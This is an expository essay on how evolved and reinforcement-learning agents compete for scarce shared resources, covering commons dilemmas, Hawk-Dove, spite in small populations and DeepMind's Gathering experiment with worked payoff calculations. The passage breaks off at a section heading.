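# How evolved and trained agents compete for scarce shared resources: harvesting while rivals are absent, displacing the weak, and concealment

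## Limited resources and when taking from others pays

Competition for shared resources among artificial agents is a topic in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, and in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs adjust their behaviour by trial and error in one world. Researchers in both fields build simulations in which many agents depend on one limited supply, such as food on a grid or a computer's processor time. The agents usually start out behaving randomly and change as the simulation runs. Some end up removing rivals and harvesting in their absence, guarding territory, or running on processor time that would otherwise have gone to other programs. Researchers call such behaviour emergent when nobody programmed it or directly rewarded it.

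Simulating ecosystems is appealing partly because real ones are hard to control and measure, and because experiments can damage wild populations, as Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. They also hope that simulated ecology might be a way to produce machine intelligence.

The word "emergent" needs some care, because designers nearly always supply the means of attack. Bejjani and colleagues gave some of their agents an attack action, and each player in Gathering, a 2017 fruit-collecting game, has a beam that temporarily removes a rival from the game. The designers left open whether, when and against whom an agent would use the attack.

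### A world, a supply and two ways of changing

Scheutz's *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games* describes a simple world, a square plane 1,800 units on a side where one new food item worth 800 units of energy appears at a random spot in every cycle. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per cycle to stay alive and 16 more while it moves. It disappears if it runs out of energy and copies itself if it stores enough. Because a moving agent uses 17 units per cycle, the plane can support at most about 47 moving agents, and fewer once fights and offspring also use energy. Ecologists call this limit the carrying capacity, the number of agents that a resource can support without running down.

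Other worlds limit the supply differently. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built an orchard where apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby. If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the game resets. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) instead vary the energy agents need to stay alive. Each agent uses 0.05 units per step while the population is at or below 800. Above 800, the amount rises with the square of the excess, reaching about 86 times the base rate at 2,000 agents. In Tierra, a world of self-replicating programs from the early 1990s, the scarce resources are processor time and memory.

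Scheutz's agents copy themselves exactly, so successful kinds become more common but no new kind ever appears. Digital evolution adds mutation. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues, each agent's policy, the rule that turns what it senses into an action, is a small neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. An agent that has gathered enough water, energy and biomass can reproduce, and its child inherits its weights with a little random noise added to each. Bejjani and colleagues describe this world formally as a stochastic game, the usual mathematical frame for several agents acting in one changing world, but they remove the reward, so nothing scores the agents, and add a record of who is alive and who descends from whom.

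A simpler model shows most clearly how selection can shape behaviour without a goal. In *Evolution of innate behavioral strategies through competitive population dynamics*, Liang and Brinkman (2022) scattered 500 agents over a grid of 128 by 128 sites. Each site had one of five resource levels and room for one agent. Each agent inherited five numbers, the rates at which it left sites of each level. Its birth rate depended only on the site it occupied, so no set of numbers had a built-in advantage. Offspring inherited a copy of the numbers with random changes, and periodic culls removed agents at random until 500 remained. After 20,000 culls, agents were leaving sites of the three poorest levels at a rate of about 9, out of a maximum of 10, and the richest sites at about 0.5. This preference for rich sites arose without being programmed, because agents that happened to stay on them had more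 children, and a random cull leaves more survivors in a large family than in a small one.

Fitness here is an outcome, the number of surviving copies or offspring an individual leaves compared with others in its population. Liang and Brinkman could derive a formula after the fact for what the successful agents were in effect maximising, but only when agents were sparse. In crowded worlds, interactions between agents changed which numbers did best, and no such formula was available. The shorthand "evolution optimises fitness" is therefore safest where agents rarely meet, but competition over resources mostly happens where they meet all the time.

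Reinforcement learning changes an agent's behaviour during its life. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward (for example, 1 for an apple and 0 otherwise), and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase total future reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) write the total that each agent maximises as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With their default of 0.99, an apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. An action that yields no immediate reward, such as driving off a competitor before eating, is therefore worthwhile only if the later harvest comes soon enough or is large enough.

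Each agent learns by correcting its estimates of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally acts at random. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the next situation. Each agent treats its rivals as part of the environment and does not reason about how they learn.

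A reinforcement learner maximises its own reward, so it benefits from a rival's loss only if that leaves more for it to collect. Under selection, a lineage's success depends on how many copies it leaves relative to others, so it can benefit from a rival's loss even when its members eat nothing extra.

Evolution and learning can also run in the same world. Ge and Cheng compared agents whose networks changed only through inheritance with agents that also learned from reward during life. The learners reached higher fitness scores in training. But when the networks were frozen and the populations competed for space, the winner varied with the training run and the setting. Three training runs per condition provide only weak evidence for any ranking, but the results suggest that training scores are a poor predictor of which population survives when they compete.

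### What a unit taken costs

A common-pool resource is hard to fence off and shrinks for everyone when one agent takes from it. Perolat and colleagues list fisheries, groundwater and grazing land among their examples. For renewable supplies, they separate the stock (the fish in the sea) from the flow (this year's new fish). The flow depends on the stock, so a harvest that cuts into the stock lowers every later harvest.

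Suppose twelve agents share a pool, and taking one unit now gives the taker 1 but reduces regrowth by 3, a loss the group shares equally. The taker loses 0.25 of its gain and ends up 0.75 ahead, while the other eleven lose 2.75 between them. Every agent has the same incentive, so all twelve take a unit, and each gains 1 but loses 3, for a net loss of 2. An agent that alone held back would lose 2.75, because it would gain nothing and still share the losses caused by the others. This outcome is the tragedy of the commons. Perolat and colleagues give the general rule from economic theory that agents keep taking as long as their own share of the added loss is smaller than their gain.

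Whether taking a unit is worthwhile depends on the size of the group. A sole owner would bear the whole loss of 3 and leave the unit alone. Two agents would bear 1.5 each and also leave it. With three agents, the taker would break even, and with four or more, it gains by taking.

The even split of a fixed cost is a simplification, and a regrowth rule shows the damage more directly. In the common-pool game of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), an unrestrained player takes an equal share of the whole stock and a restrained one takes half as much. Whatever remains, S′, grows to S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), where k is the largest stock that the world can hold and growth stops at k. Start with a full stock of 100:

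- If everyone is restrained, 50 units remain and grow back to 100.
- If half the players are restrained, 25 remain and grow to 62.5. The next round ends at about 42, and the stock keeps falling towards zero.
- If nobody is restrained, nothing remains, and nothing grows from nothing.

The remainder can at most triple in a round, so the formula implies that the stock lasts only if more than two thirds of the players hold back. If three quarters hold back, it settles at about 44. In a group of twelve, one or two defectors would do limited harm, but four or more would eventually exhaust the stock.

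Ruin is not inevitable. The rule assumes agents that cannot bargain, punish or exclude one another, and Perolat and colleagues note that human communities frequently organise themselves to use a commons without destroying it. In one laboratory game they cite, people often did this by dividing the resource into territories. Language models have done worse, at least in the orchard game of *OpenSocialJax* (2026), where current frontier models exhaust the fruit within each trial.

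### Greed and fear

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by a choice that leaves all worse off when all make it. The standard way to study one is to strip it down to two players who each either cooperate (hold back, in the case of a commons) or defect (take). Four payoffs then describe the game. R is the reward that each player gets when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

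- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both.

They call T > R greed because a player then gains by exploiting a cooperator, and P > S fear because defecting then protects a player against a defector. The labels describe payoff differences, not feelings.

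Leibo and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 4 and the cooperator gets S = 0. Mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection (3 against 1) and being exploited (3 against 0), and its combined payoff of 6 exceeds the combined payoff of 4 when one player exploits the other. Greed is present because exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one (4 against 3), and fear is present because defecting against a defector pays more than being exploited (1 against 0). Defecting therefore pays better whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. The table compares these payoffs with those of two other classic games from the same work and of the twelve harvesters, with one agent as one player and the other eleven, all acting alike,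 as the other.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| Twelve harvesters | 0 | −2.75 | 0.75 | −2 | yes | yes |

In Stag Hunt, an agent defects only because the other might, so a credible assurance of cooperation would solve the problem. The same assurance makes matters worse in Chicken, because a greedy player can exploit a reliable cooperator.

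Agents in a simulated world, however, have no single action that counts as defecting. They move, eat, turn and sometimes fire, and cooperation is at best a description of the whole pattern. Leibo and colleagues therefore measure some feature of a policy, such as how aggressive it is, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. They then let policies of each type play one another and record the long-run rewards. If the four resulting averages satisfy the inequalities, the world is a sequential social dilemma. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) applies this method to a common-pool game between language-model agents, where P exceeds S by only a small margin.

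The verdict depends somewhat on where the experimenter sets the thresholds. It also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn, which Leibo and colleagues regard as the main reason for going beyond payoff tables. In Wolfpack, their game of two hunters and one prey, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone because it takes coordination, so larger networks learned to cooperate more. Where the aggressive policy is harder to learn, larger networks can be expected to make agents more aggressive.

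### Hawks and doves

The Hawk-Dove game covers a case that a commons model does not, where two agents reach the same item and only fighting can settle who gets it. The item is worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury subtracts C from what it gains. A dove threatens but retreats if the other attacks. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets 0. Two doves split the item, for an average of V/2 each. Two hawks each win half the time and are injured the other half, so each averages (V − C)/2.

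With V = 2 and C = 8, a hawk gets 2 against a dove and −3 against another hawk, while a dove gets 1 against a dove and 0 against a hawk. A lone hawk among doves therefore gets 2 while the others get 1, and a lone dove among hawks gets 0 while the others get −3. Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so neither takes over. When V is below C, the population settles where both types average the same, which happens when hawks make up a share V/C, here 2/8 or one quarter. A hawk then averages 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 2 = 0.75, and a dove averages 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. A population of doves alone would average 1, so fighting lowers the average by a quarter. If V is at least as large as C, hawks spread through the whole population.

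*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no mutant strategy can beat in reproductive fitness once most of a population follows it. Maynard Smith and Price tested five strategies in a computer tournament, including Hawk, the timid Mouse, and Retaliator, which fights conventionally and escalates only if its opponent does. Against Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so Hawk was not stable. Retaliator was stable, although Mouse did equally well against Retaliators.

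Maynard Smith and Price had set the payoffs at +60 for winning, 0 for retreating unhurt and −100 for serious injury. They also worked out that if retreating were as bad as serious injury, the result would reverse and Hawk would become the best strategy. They had in mind a species in which an animal fights only once in its life and its whole reproductive success depends on that fight. A simulated agent that will starve if it loses one meal is in much the same position, so there is no reason to expect restraint from it.

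Who meets whom can matter as much as the payoffs. In Scheutz's world, none of the agents that always fought survived against any other type, and agents that always gave way came second to last. The best type backed down whenever its opponent signalled an equal or greater readiness to fight, and it grew readier to fight after each loss and less ready after each win. Scheutz then took agents with a mediocre fixed strategy and changed only their movement, so that they steered away from their own type and towards others. In most of the settings he tried, they now outlasted every type except the best one. They fought one another less and other types more, so their own type suffered less of the harm from fighting.

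### When a rival's loss is itself a gain

The standard form of Hawk-Dove assumes a population so large that the winner gains nothing from hurting an opponent beyond the prize itself. Many simulated populations are small and capped in size. If ten equal agents compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation and one removes another, its expected share of the places rises from 1/10 to 1/9, a gain of about 11 per cent, even if it gets no extra food. Among a thousand agents, the same act raises the share from 1/1000 to 1/999, a gain of about 0.1 per cent.

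In the group of ten, the remover still comes out ahead if the attack reduces its own offspring by less than a ninth. In the group of a thousand, the limit is about one part in a thousand, and almost any real fight would reduce its offspring by more than that. The limit is lower in the larger group because every survivor, including bystanders, shares the benefit of reduced competition.

Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) generalise this in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. In a well-mixed population of N individuals, selection favours indiscriminate harm when −c + b/N > 0, where c is the direct cost to the attacker and b is the total benefit of the reduced competition. The attacker receives 1/N of that benefit. (In the example it receives a ninth, because the dead rival takes no share.) One of their cases is the "super-territory",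 an area larger than its holder needs, which keeps others from breeding. In their model, selection favours a territory size inversely proportional to N, so halving the population doubles the favoured size.

They insist that such harm is selfish, because biologists reserve "spite" for harm that leaves the attacker worse off in the long run. Patel and colleagues show that spite can evolve only if attackers single out individuals less related to them than the rest, so that relatives collect the benefit. Attacking whoever is nearest in a small capped world needs no such explanation, because the attacker itself benefits.

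Whether a population counts as small depends partly on how locally its members compete. Patel and colleagues' argument also applies to a neighbourhood whose members compete for the same few places, such as wasp larvae inside one host. On a grid like Liang and Brinkman's, where a newborn must land on one of four adjacent sites, an agent may have only a handful of real competitors even if the grid holds hundreds of agents. Population size also matters in the quite different model of *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), which studies how offers and refusals evolve in a bargaining game. Under strong selection, spite was rarer among 100 players than among 10 or 20.

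Purely local comparison can make a population much more aggressive. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) discusses a 2003 proposal by J. Morgan and K. Steiglitz, in which a strategy spreads according to its own payoff minus its opponent's. Standard models subtract the population average instead, which rules spite out. Under the modified rule, with the resource and the harm from injury unchanged from the Hawk-Dove example above, a hawk that meets a dove scores 2 − 0 = 2, the dove scores −2, and two of a kind score 0. Hawks therefore spread until no doves remain, although each then loses 3 in every encounter. Subtracting only half of the opponent's payoff still raises the stable share of hawks from one quarter to three quarters.

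Reinforcement learners in a fixed group leave no offspring and don't compete for places in a next generation, so removing a rival benefits them only by leaving more food. Aggression in a learning experiment and in an evolutionary one may therefore look identical but have different causes. The remedies should differ too. More food ought to make the learners less aggressive, while in a capped population the incentive to remove a neighbour can remain even when food is plentiful.

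### What "sneaky" can mean

People who watch these simulations are quick to use words like "sneaky", and two patterns of behavior fit the ordinary sense of that word reasonably well. An agent may take advantage of another that cannot respond because it is absent, disabled or unable to detect the loss. An agent may also gain by withholding a signal or sending a false one, so that others respond to a situation that does not exist. The word also suggests an intention, which is harder to identify than behavior because nobody knows the intentions of a network with a few thousand weights, if it can have any. Neither pattern requires a plan, since selection or reward can produce both if the behavior benefits the agent.

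Maynard Smith and Price sketched how false signals could arise. The best reply to a Hawk in their tournament was to retreat at once, so an animal that merely looks uncontrollably fierce will also make opponents retreat. Feigning rage is then an advantage, and it spreads. Once most of the rage is feigned, selection favours individuals that discount the display and call the bluff. A sign of real madness that no one can fake then becomes valuable. They suggested musth in bull elephants as a candidate for such a sign. During musth, a dark fluid runs down the animal's face and other elephants keep away.

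Scheutz's world is also open to bluffing. His agents announce their readiness to fight before each contest, and the most successful type gives way to any announcement at least as high as its own. He allows in principle for untruthful signals, though the agents he describes announce their real readiness. A mutant that announced more readiness than it had would collect food without fighting until the others began to ignore announcements.

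Experiments can test for both patterns without assuming anything about motives. If an agent is exploiting a rival's absence, it should take resources at a different rate when the experimenter brings the rival back or gives the rival a way to respond. If the rate stays the same, the agent is not exploiting the absence. If an agent's advantage comes from a false signal, scrambling the signal should remove the advantage. Withheld signals are harder to test for, because an agent that keeps quiet looks the same from outside as one that never had a way to signal.

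## Removing a rival and harvesting while it is away

An agent in Gathering can remove its rival by firing at it instead of waiting for it to leave. Leibo and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built the game to see whether learning alone would produce conflict over a shared supply. They could set how long each removal lasted, which comes close to the test for exploited absence described above, since agents that fire in order to be alone should fire less when removals are very short.

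### The game and the learners

Two players move around a small grid. A player earns 1 point by stepping onto an apple, which then disappears and returns after a fixed number of frames, N_apple. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead. A player hit twice is tagged and removed from the game for N_tagged frames. Tagging does not change either player's score, so the shooter's only possible benefit is time to collect apples without competition.

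Each player sees a coloured picture of the grid that reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It has eight actions: four steps, two turns, firing and standing still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Leibo and colleagues measured behaviour after 40 million steps of training, or about 40,000 episodes. (The 40 million "rounds" in Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* would be a thousand times as many, if a round means an episode.)

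The learners are deep Q-networks, in which a neural network supplies the reward estimates described earlier. If Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in situation s, and a step brings reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the correction is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term "max Q(s′, a′)" is the highest estimate for any action in the new situation, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for firing is 10, the shot brings no reward, and the best estimate in the new situation is 12. If γ is 0.99, the algorithm adjusts the estimate toward 0 + 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. If α is 0.1, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way there, to about 10.19.

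An action that earns no points can become attractive in this way. A player that happens to be alone picks more apples, which raises its estimates for situations without a rival. The hit that removes the rival leads to such a situation, so its estimate rises next, followed by the estimates for the earlier hit and for lining up the shot. The players discover all this by accident, because at the start of training they act entirely at random and so fire on about one step in eight. The share of random actions falls to a tenth as training goes on.

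Each player also keeps a store of recent steps, called a replay buffer, and the algorithm draws random samples from it for its corrections. The default buffer holds 100,000 steps, or about a hundred episodes. New steps replace old ones, so the buffer roughly keeps up with changes in the rival's play.

### When the agents fired

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times the agents fired divided by the time both players were in the game. Agents fired a lot if they had learned where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less if they had learned where apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate did change later, it almost always rose.

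Agents in Gathering fought more when removal lasted longer, because a longer removal gives the shooter more time to harvest alone. The length of removal is called the "conflict cost", but that cost falls on the player that gets hit. In the Hawk-Dove game, attackers risk injury themselves, so a higher cost of injury makes hawks rarer. A shooter in Gathering loses only the time it spends aiming and risks only what its rival does on returning.

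The effect of removal time is the best evidence that the agents fired because doing so removed their rival, but the measure may exaggerate this effect. If it includes shots fired while a player is alone, longer removals would raise the rate even if nobody became more aggressive, because they shrink the time in the denominator. Leibo and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such shots. This problem is less likely to explain the effect of scarcity, because they varied the supply of apples separately from removal time.

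Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained where apples were plentiful with agents trained where they were scarce. They kept the delay before an apple returned the same throughout each training run, and they do not report any agent that turned aggressive because it saw the food running out. Some press coverage misread the role of scarcity. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) describes a pair that began peacefully and started using the laser as the fruit ran low.

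### When a shot pays for itself

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the agents might behave like this. Suppose the world supplies 0.2 apples per step and two players share them equally, so each gets 0.1. One player then spends 10 steps aiming at its rival and hitting it twice, picking no apples in that time, and the rival stays away for the next 25 steps.

Without discounting, the shooter gives up 10 × 0.1 = 1 apple. While alone it gets 0.2 apples a step instead of 0.1, a gain of 25 × 0.1 = 2.5. Discounting changes the balance because the loss comes first and the gain later:

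| Discount factor | Apples given up while aiming | Extra apples while alone | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1.00 | 2.50 | +1.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.01 | +1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.32 | −0.33 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, an apple 25 steps in the future is worth about 0.07 of an apple now, so most of the agent's time alone adds little value and tagging the rival is no longer worthwhile. Tagging becomes worthwhile above a discount factor of about 0.945.

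Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with a higher discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight, learned to tag more readily. They suggest this is because tagging is rewarded only through apples collected later. But when apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to tag, because the apples came back faster than one player could collect them.

Scarcity is less straightforward than it looks. If the supply in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.1 apples a step, the loss and the gain both halve, and tagging pays or fails to pay exactly as before. What matters is whether a lone player can use what its rival would have taken. Suppose a player can pick at most 0.3 apples a step, and ignore discounting:

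- With a supply of 0.4, each player gets 0.2 when both are present and 0.3 when alone. Aiming costs 2 apples and the absence brings 2.5, so tagging still pays.
- With a supply of 0.5, each gets 0.25 when both are present and still only 0.3 when alone. Aiming costs 2.5 apples and the absence brings 1.25.
- With a supply of 0.6 or more, both players already pick as fast as they can. The absence brings nothing, and the time spent aiming is a pure loss.

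Tagging stops being worthwhile once supply reaches about 0.43, well before there is enough for everybody. Below 0.3, further scarcity makes no difference in this model. It might in the real game, where a player can aim while waiting for the next apple and lose nothing by it.

The calculation leaves out retaliation, missed shots and the chance that the rival fires first. It also assumes that a player already knows how to aim, which the agents had to learn.

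### Estimating payoffs from play

To find out what kind of dilemma Gathering was, Leibo and colleagues estimated R, S, T and P as described earlier, by having cooperators and defectors play each other. The cooperators were policies from worlds with many apples and short removals, where agents had learned to fire little, and the defectors were policies from worlds with few apples and long removals. They drew new pairs for each episode until the average rewards settled, and repeated this for each combination of N_apple and N_tagged they tested.

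Some of these combinations produced no dilemma. Most of those that did were prisoner's dilemmas, with both greed and fear. There was greed because a player that removed a peaceful rival could collect all the apples, and fear because a player that never fired did worse against an aggressive rival than one that fired back. Two aggressive players typically took turns removing each other, and each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never did.

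The illustration above gives the same ranking over 70 steps if we ignore discounting and assume that while one player aims, the other picks its usual 0.1 apples a step. The apples the shooter leaves are lost to both, since an apple starts coming back only after someone has picked it.

- Two peaceful players get 7 apples each.
- A player that tags a peaceful rival twice gets 10, from two periods of 25 steps alone. The rival gets 2.
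- Two players that take turns tagging each other get 6 each: 5 while alone and 1 while the other aims.

With T = 10, R = 7, P = 6 and S = 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Firing back raises a victim's harvest from 2 to 6. The group loses little from mutual tagging in this example, because the player that remains can pick everything and the only waste is the time spent aiming. The loss would be larger if one player could not keep up with the supply.

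The estimated matrices may not represent the payoffs of cooperation and defection in general, because the cooperators had learned in worlds where there was little to fight over. They may have been bad at dodging because they had seldom needed to do it, in which case a low S would partly reflect their inexperience.

Agents can score much lower against unfamiliar opponents, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed with several first-person grid games in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of independent learners that differed only in random seed, then swapped partners between pairs. In laser tag, where a player scores by tagging the other, the swap cut the average reward from 30.44 to 20.03 on the simplest of three maps, a loss of 34 per cent. On the map where players could see least of the world, the loss was 72 per cent. In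 an apple-picking game without tagging, it was only 0.3 per cent. Gathering combines apple-picking with tagging, so the error in its estimated payoffs probably falls between these extremes and should be largest where the players fight most.

Newer training methods have not removed the problem. In the pursuit game in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), two chasers both score when either catches a runner. Chasers trained with a standard independent method did well with the partner and runner they had trained with, but many left the chasing to their partner or relied on habits that worked only with that partner or against that runner.

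A payoff matrix also doesn't determine what the learners will do. In the rich worlds, the agents learned to fire relatively little, and Leibo and colleagues used those agents as the cooperators when they built the matrices. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) therefore overstates their findings when it says they show that independent learners converge to defection even when cooperation would give everyone a higher reward.

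Researchers have since extended the method to unequal players and larger groups, which a two-by-two matrix with one set of payoffs cannot describe. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives each of two unequal players its own R, S, T and P and requires the inequalities to hold for both. For larger groups, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes the Schelling diagram, which plots a player's payoffs for cooperating and for defecting as the number of other cooperators changes. The diagram also shows how many players must cooperate before each of them does better than if everyone defected. For the twelve harvesters in the earlier table, each of whom loses 0.25 for every unit anyone takes, that number is five. If seven take, the five who hold back lose 1.75 each, less than the net 2 each harvester loses when all twelve take.

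### Larger networks fought more in one game and less in another

Leibo and colleagues also varied the learners while keeping the games the same. In Gathering, larger networks tagged more. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), the account of the work on DeepMind's website, adds that this held at every level of scarcity they tried. Their other game, Wolfpack, shows that more capable agents are not always more aggressive.

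In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and capture it when either one touches it. Every wolf within a set distance of the capture gets a reward, and the reward per wolf is higher if both are there. This reflects the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Neither wolf can remove the other. Defecting means hunting alone, and Leibo and colleagues measured it by how far the average number of wolves at a capture fell short of two.

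Larger rewards for joint captures and a larger capture distance both led to more hunting together. Some wolves met first and then went after the prey as a pair, while others found the prey alone and waited beside it for their partner. Depending on the settings, the estimated payoffs included all three classic dilemmas (Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt).

The table shows how changes to the learners affected defection, meaning tagging in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack.

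| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more | more |
| Larger replay buffer | less | less |
| Larger network | more | less |

Leibo and colleagues explain the last row with the point made earlier about Wolfpack, that a larger network helps with whichever policy is harder to learn. In Gathering, tagging is harder because an aggressive player has to track a moving target and hit it twice, while a peaceful player can pick apples and nearly ignore the other player.

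They explain the effect of the replay buffer similarly. A tenfold larger buffer gives an agent more experience of its rival's behaviour, which they suggest helps more with dodging than with aiming. In Wolfpack, the larger buffer gives the wolves more chance to learn to coordinate.

These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and Leibo and colleagues report no separate measurements of aiming or dodging skill. The firing rate is a poor substitute because it counts misses as well as hits. An agent with better aim needs fewer shots for each removal, so it could fire less and still remove its rival more often. Counting removals would test the explanation more directly, as would a version of the game in which the beam aims itself. If large and small networks differ because aiming is difficult, the gap between them should shrink in that version.

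For the networks in Gathering, caring about the future mainly makes time alone more valuable, which is why the result for the discount factor differs from what the theory of repeated games would suggest. In that theory, patience usually helps cooperation because a player that cares about the future has more to lose from retaliation. This requires players who can respond to what the other did before. The networks in Gathering act on the current picture and keep no memory of earlier steps, so they cannot spare a rival for having been peaceful or punish it for an attack a hundred steps ago.

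*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) suggests that learning can also make competition worse when agents have no weapon. Johnson had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. The models had no information about its capacity or how many others there were. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a mixture of model types increased the risk of overload, although the formation of groups among the agents reduced it. The study examined learning and diversity and did not test whether larger networks fight more.

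### The objection that the designers supplied the beam

In *Artificial intelligence*, an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Loukides (2017) argues that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment and advises, "Don't give your AIs guns." If a game lets players fire at opponents, he reasons, a program that learns to play it well will do so, and there is no reason to expect it to work out a rule against shooting for itself.

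The designers supplied the attack and set no penalty for using it. They also left out most of what people use to settle such conflicts. The players cannot make agreements, pay each other or call on a third party. The amount of tagging therefore doesn't measure how aggressive learning agents are in general. A small penalty for each shot would change the calculation above, and so would a risk of injury to the shooter.

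But the agents had the same beam in every version of the game and used it at very different rates. Loukides's argument explains why they shot at all, but not why they shot more when apples were scarce. He nearly concedes this when he writes that, on DeepMind's evidence, a computer shoots only when shooting is part of an efficient strategy. It was also not obvious in advance that such simple learners would find the strategy, since shooting earns no reward itself and the extra apples come only later.

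A stronger version of the objection is that the designers wrote the result into the rules and the learners only learned it, since the break-even calculation predicts most of the pattern from the payoffs alone. That seems largely fair for scarcity and removal time. It is less fair for network size, because no payoff in the rules refers to it and its effect had opposite signs in the two games.

Loukides thinks the only interesting question is whether machines are more or less willing than people to pull the trigger, and he bets they are less willing. The experiment can't answer that because no people played. According to *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), the designers of a related orchard game gave agents a "time-out beam" partly to study phenomena seen in experiments with people.

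### Later uses of the game

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, came close to independently checking the payoff structure. They used a different learning method, actor-critic, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward to expect. Apples returned after 40 frames, a removed agent stayed out for 20, and training episodes ran for at most 100 steps.

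Wang and colleagues also produced cooperators and defectors by changing the agents' rewards instead of the number of apples. Defectors learned from their own reward alone, and cooperators learned from their own reward plus half of their rival's. They then blended the two policies in various proportions to get intermediate degrees of cooperation, and let the blends play one another. The payoffs again followed the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma, because a player earned more by being less cooperative whatever the rival did, but the two players together earned more when both were cooperative.

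Both kinds of agent learned in the same world, so the result cannot be due to cooperators having learned where apples were plentiful. The cooperators might still have been unused to attacks, since they learned alongside other cooperators. The apple supply and the removal time stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test whether scarcity makes agents more aggressive.

Wang and colleagues then gave their agents a way to judge a rival by its recent behaviour, which the original learners lacked. A separate network used the last 50 frames to estimate how cooperative the rival was, mainly from how often it fired. The agent then cooperated slightly more than its rival had. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both began by tagging each other. This fits the idea that patience led to aggression in the original game partly because the players had no memory.

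Recent work that uses Gathering often studies a different question. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) has language models write a program that controls all ten players. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) notes that sharing one program turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. High scores under a shared program are not evidence that separate, self-interested learners would stop tagging.

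Later games also use a beam that earns no reward. In the *OpenSocialJax* orchard, five players controlled by language models are told that nobody gains or loses points from a zap. In the harvest game of *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), a hit removes a player for 50 steps, and firing carries no penalty beyond the time it takes. In both games, as in the twelve-player orchard of Perolat and colleagues, apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby. Removing a player therefore has a possible benefit that it could not have in Gathering. With fewer players picking, the remaining apples have more time to regrow, so a shot that helps the shooter can also protect the supply.

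## Using capacity that others leave idle

The players in Gathering got time alone with the resource by removing a rival. Agents can also get it without removing anyone, because most users of a shared resource leave it idle now and then. The clearest example is a radio channel divided into short time slots. A message gets through if only one station transmits in the slot, but if two transmit, the messages collide and both are lost. An unused slot can't be saved for later, so a station that fills a slot nobody else wanted takes nothing from the others. Engineers measure throughput, the share of slots that carry a successful message, which can be at most 1 per channel.

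### Finding the gaps in a schedule

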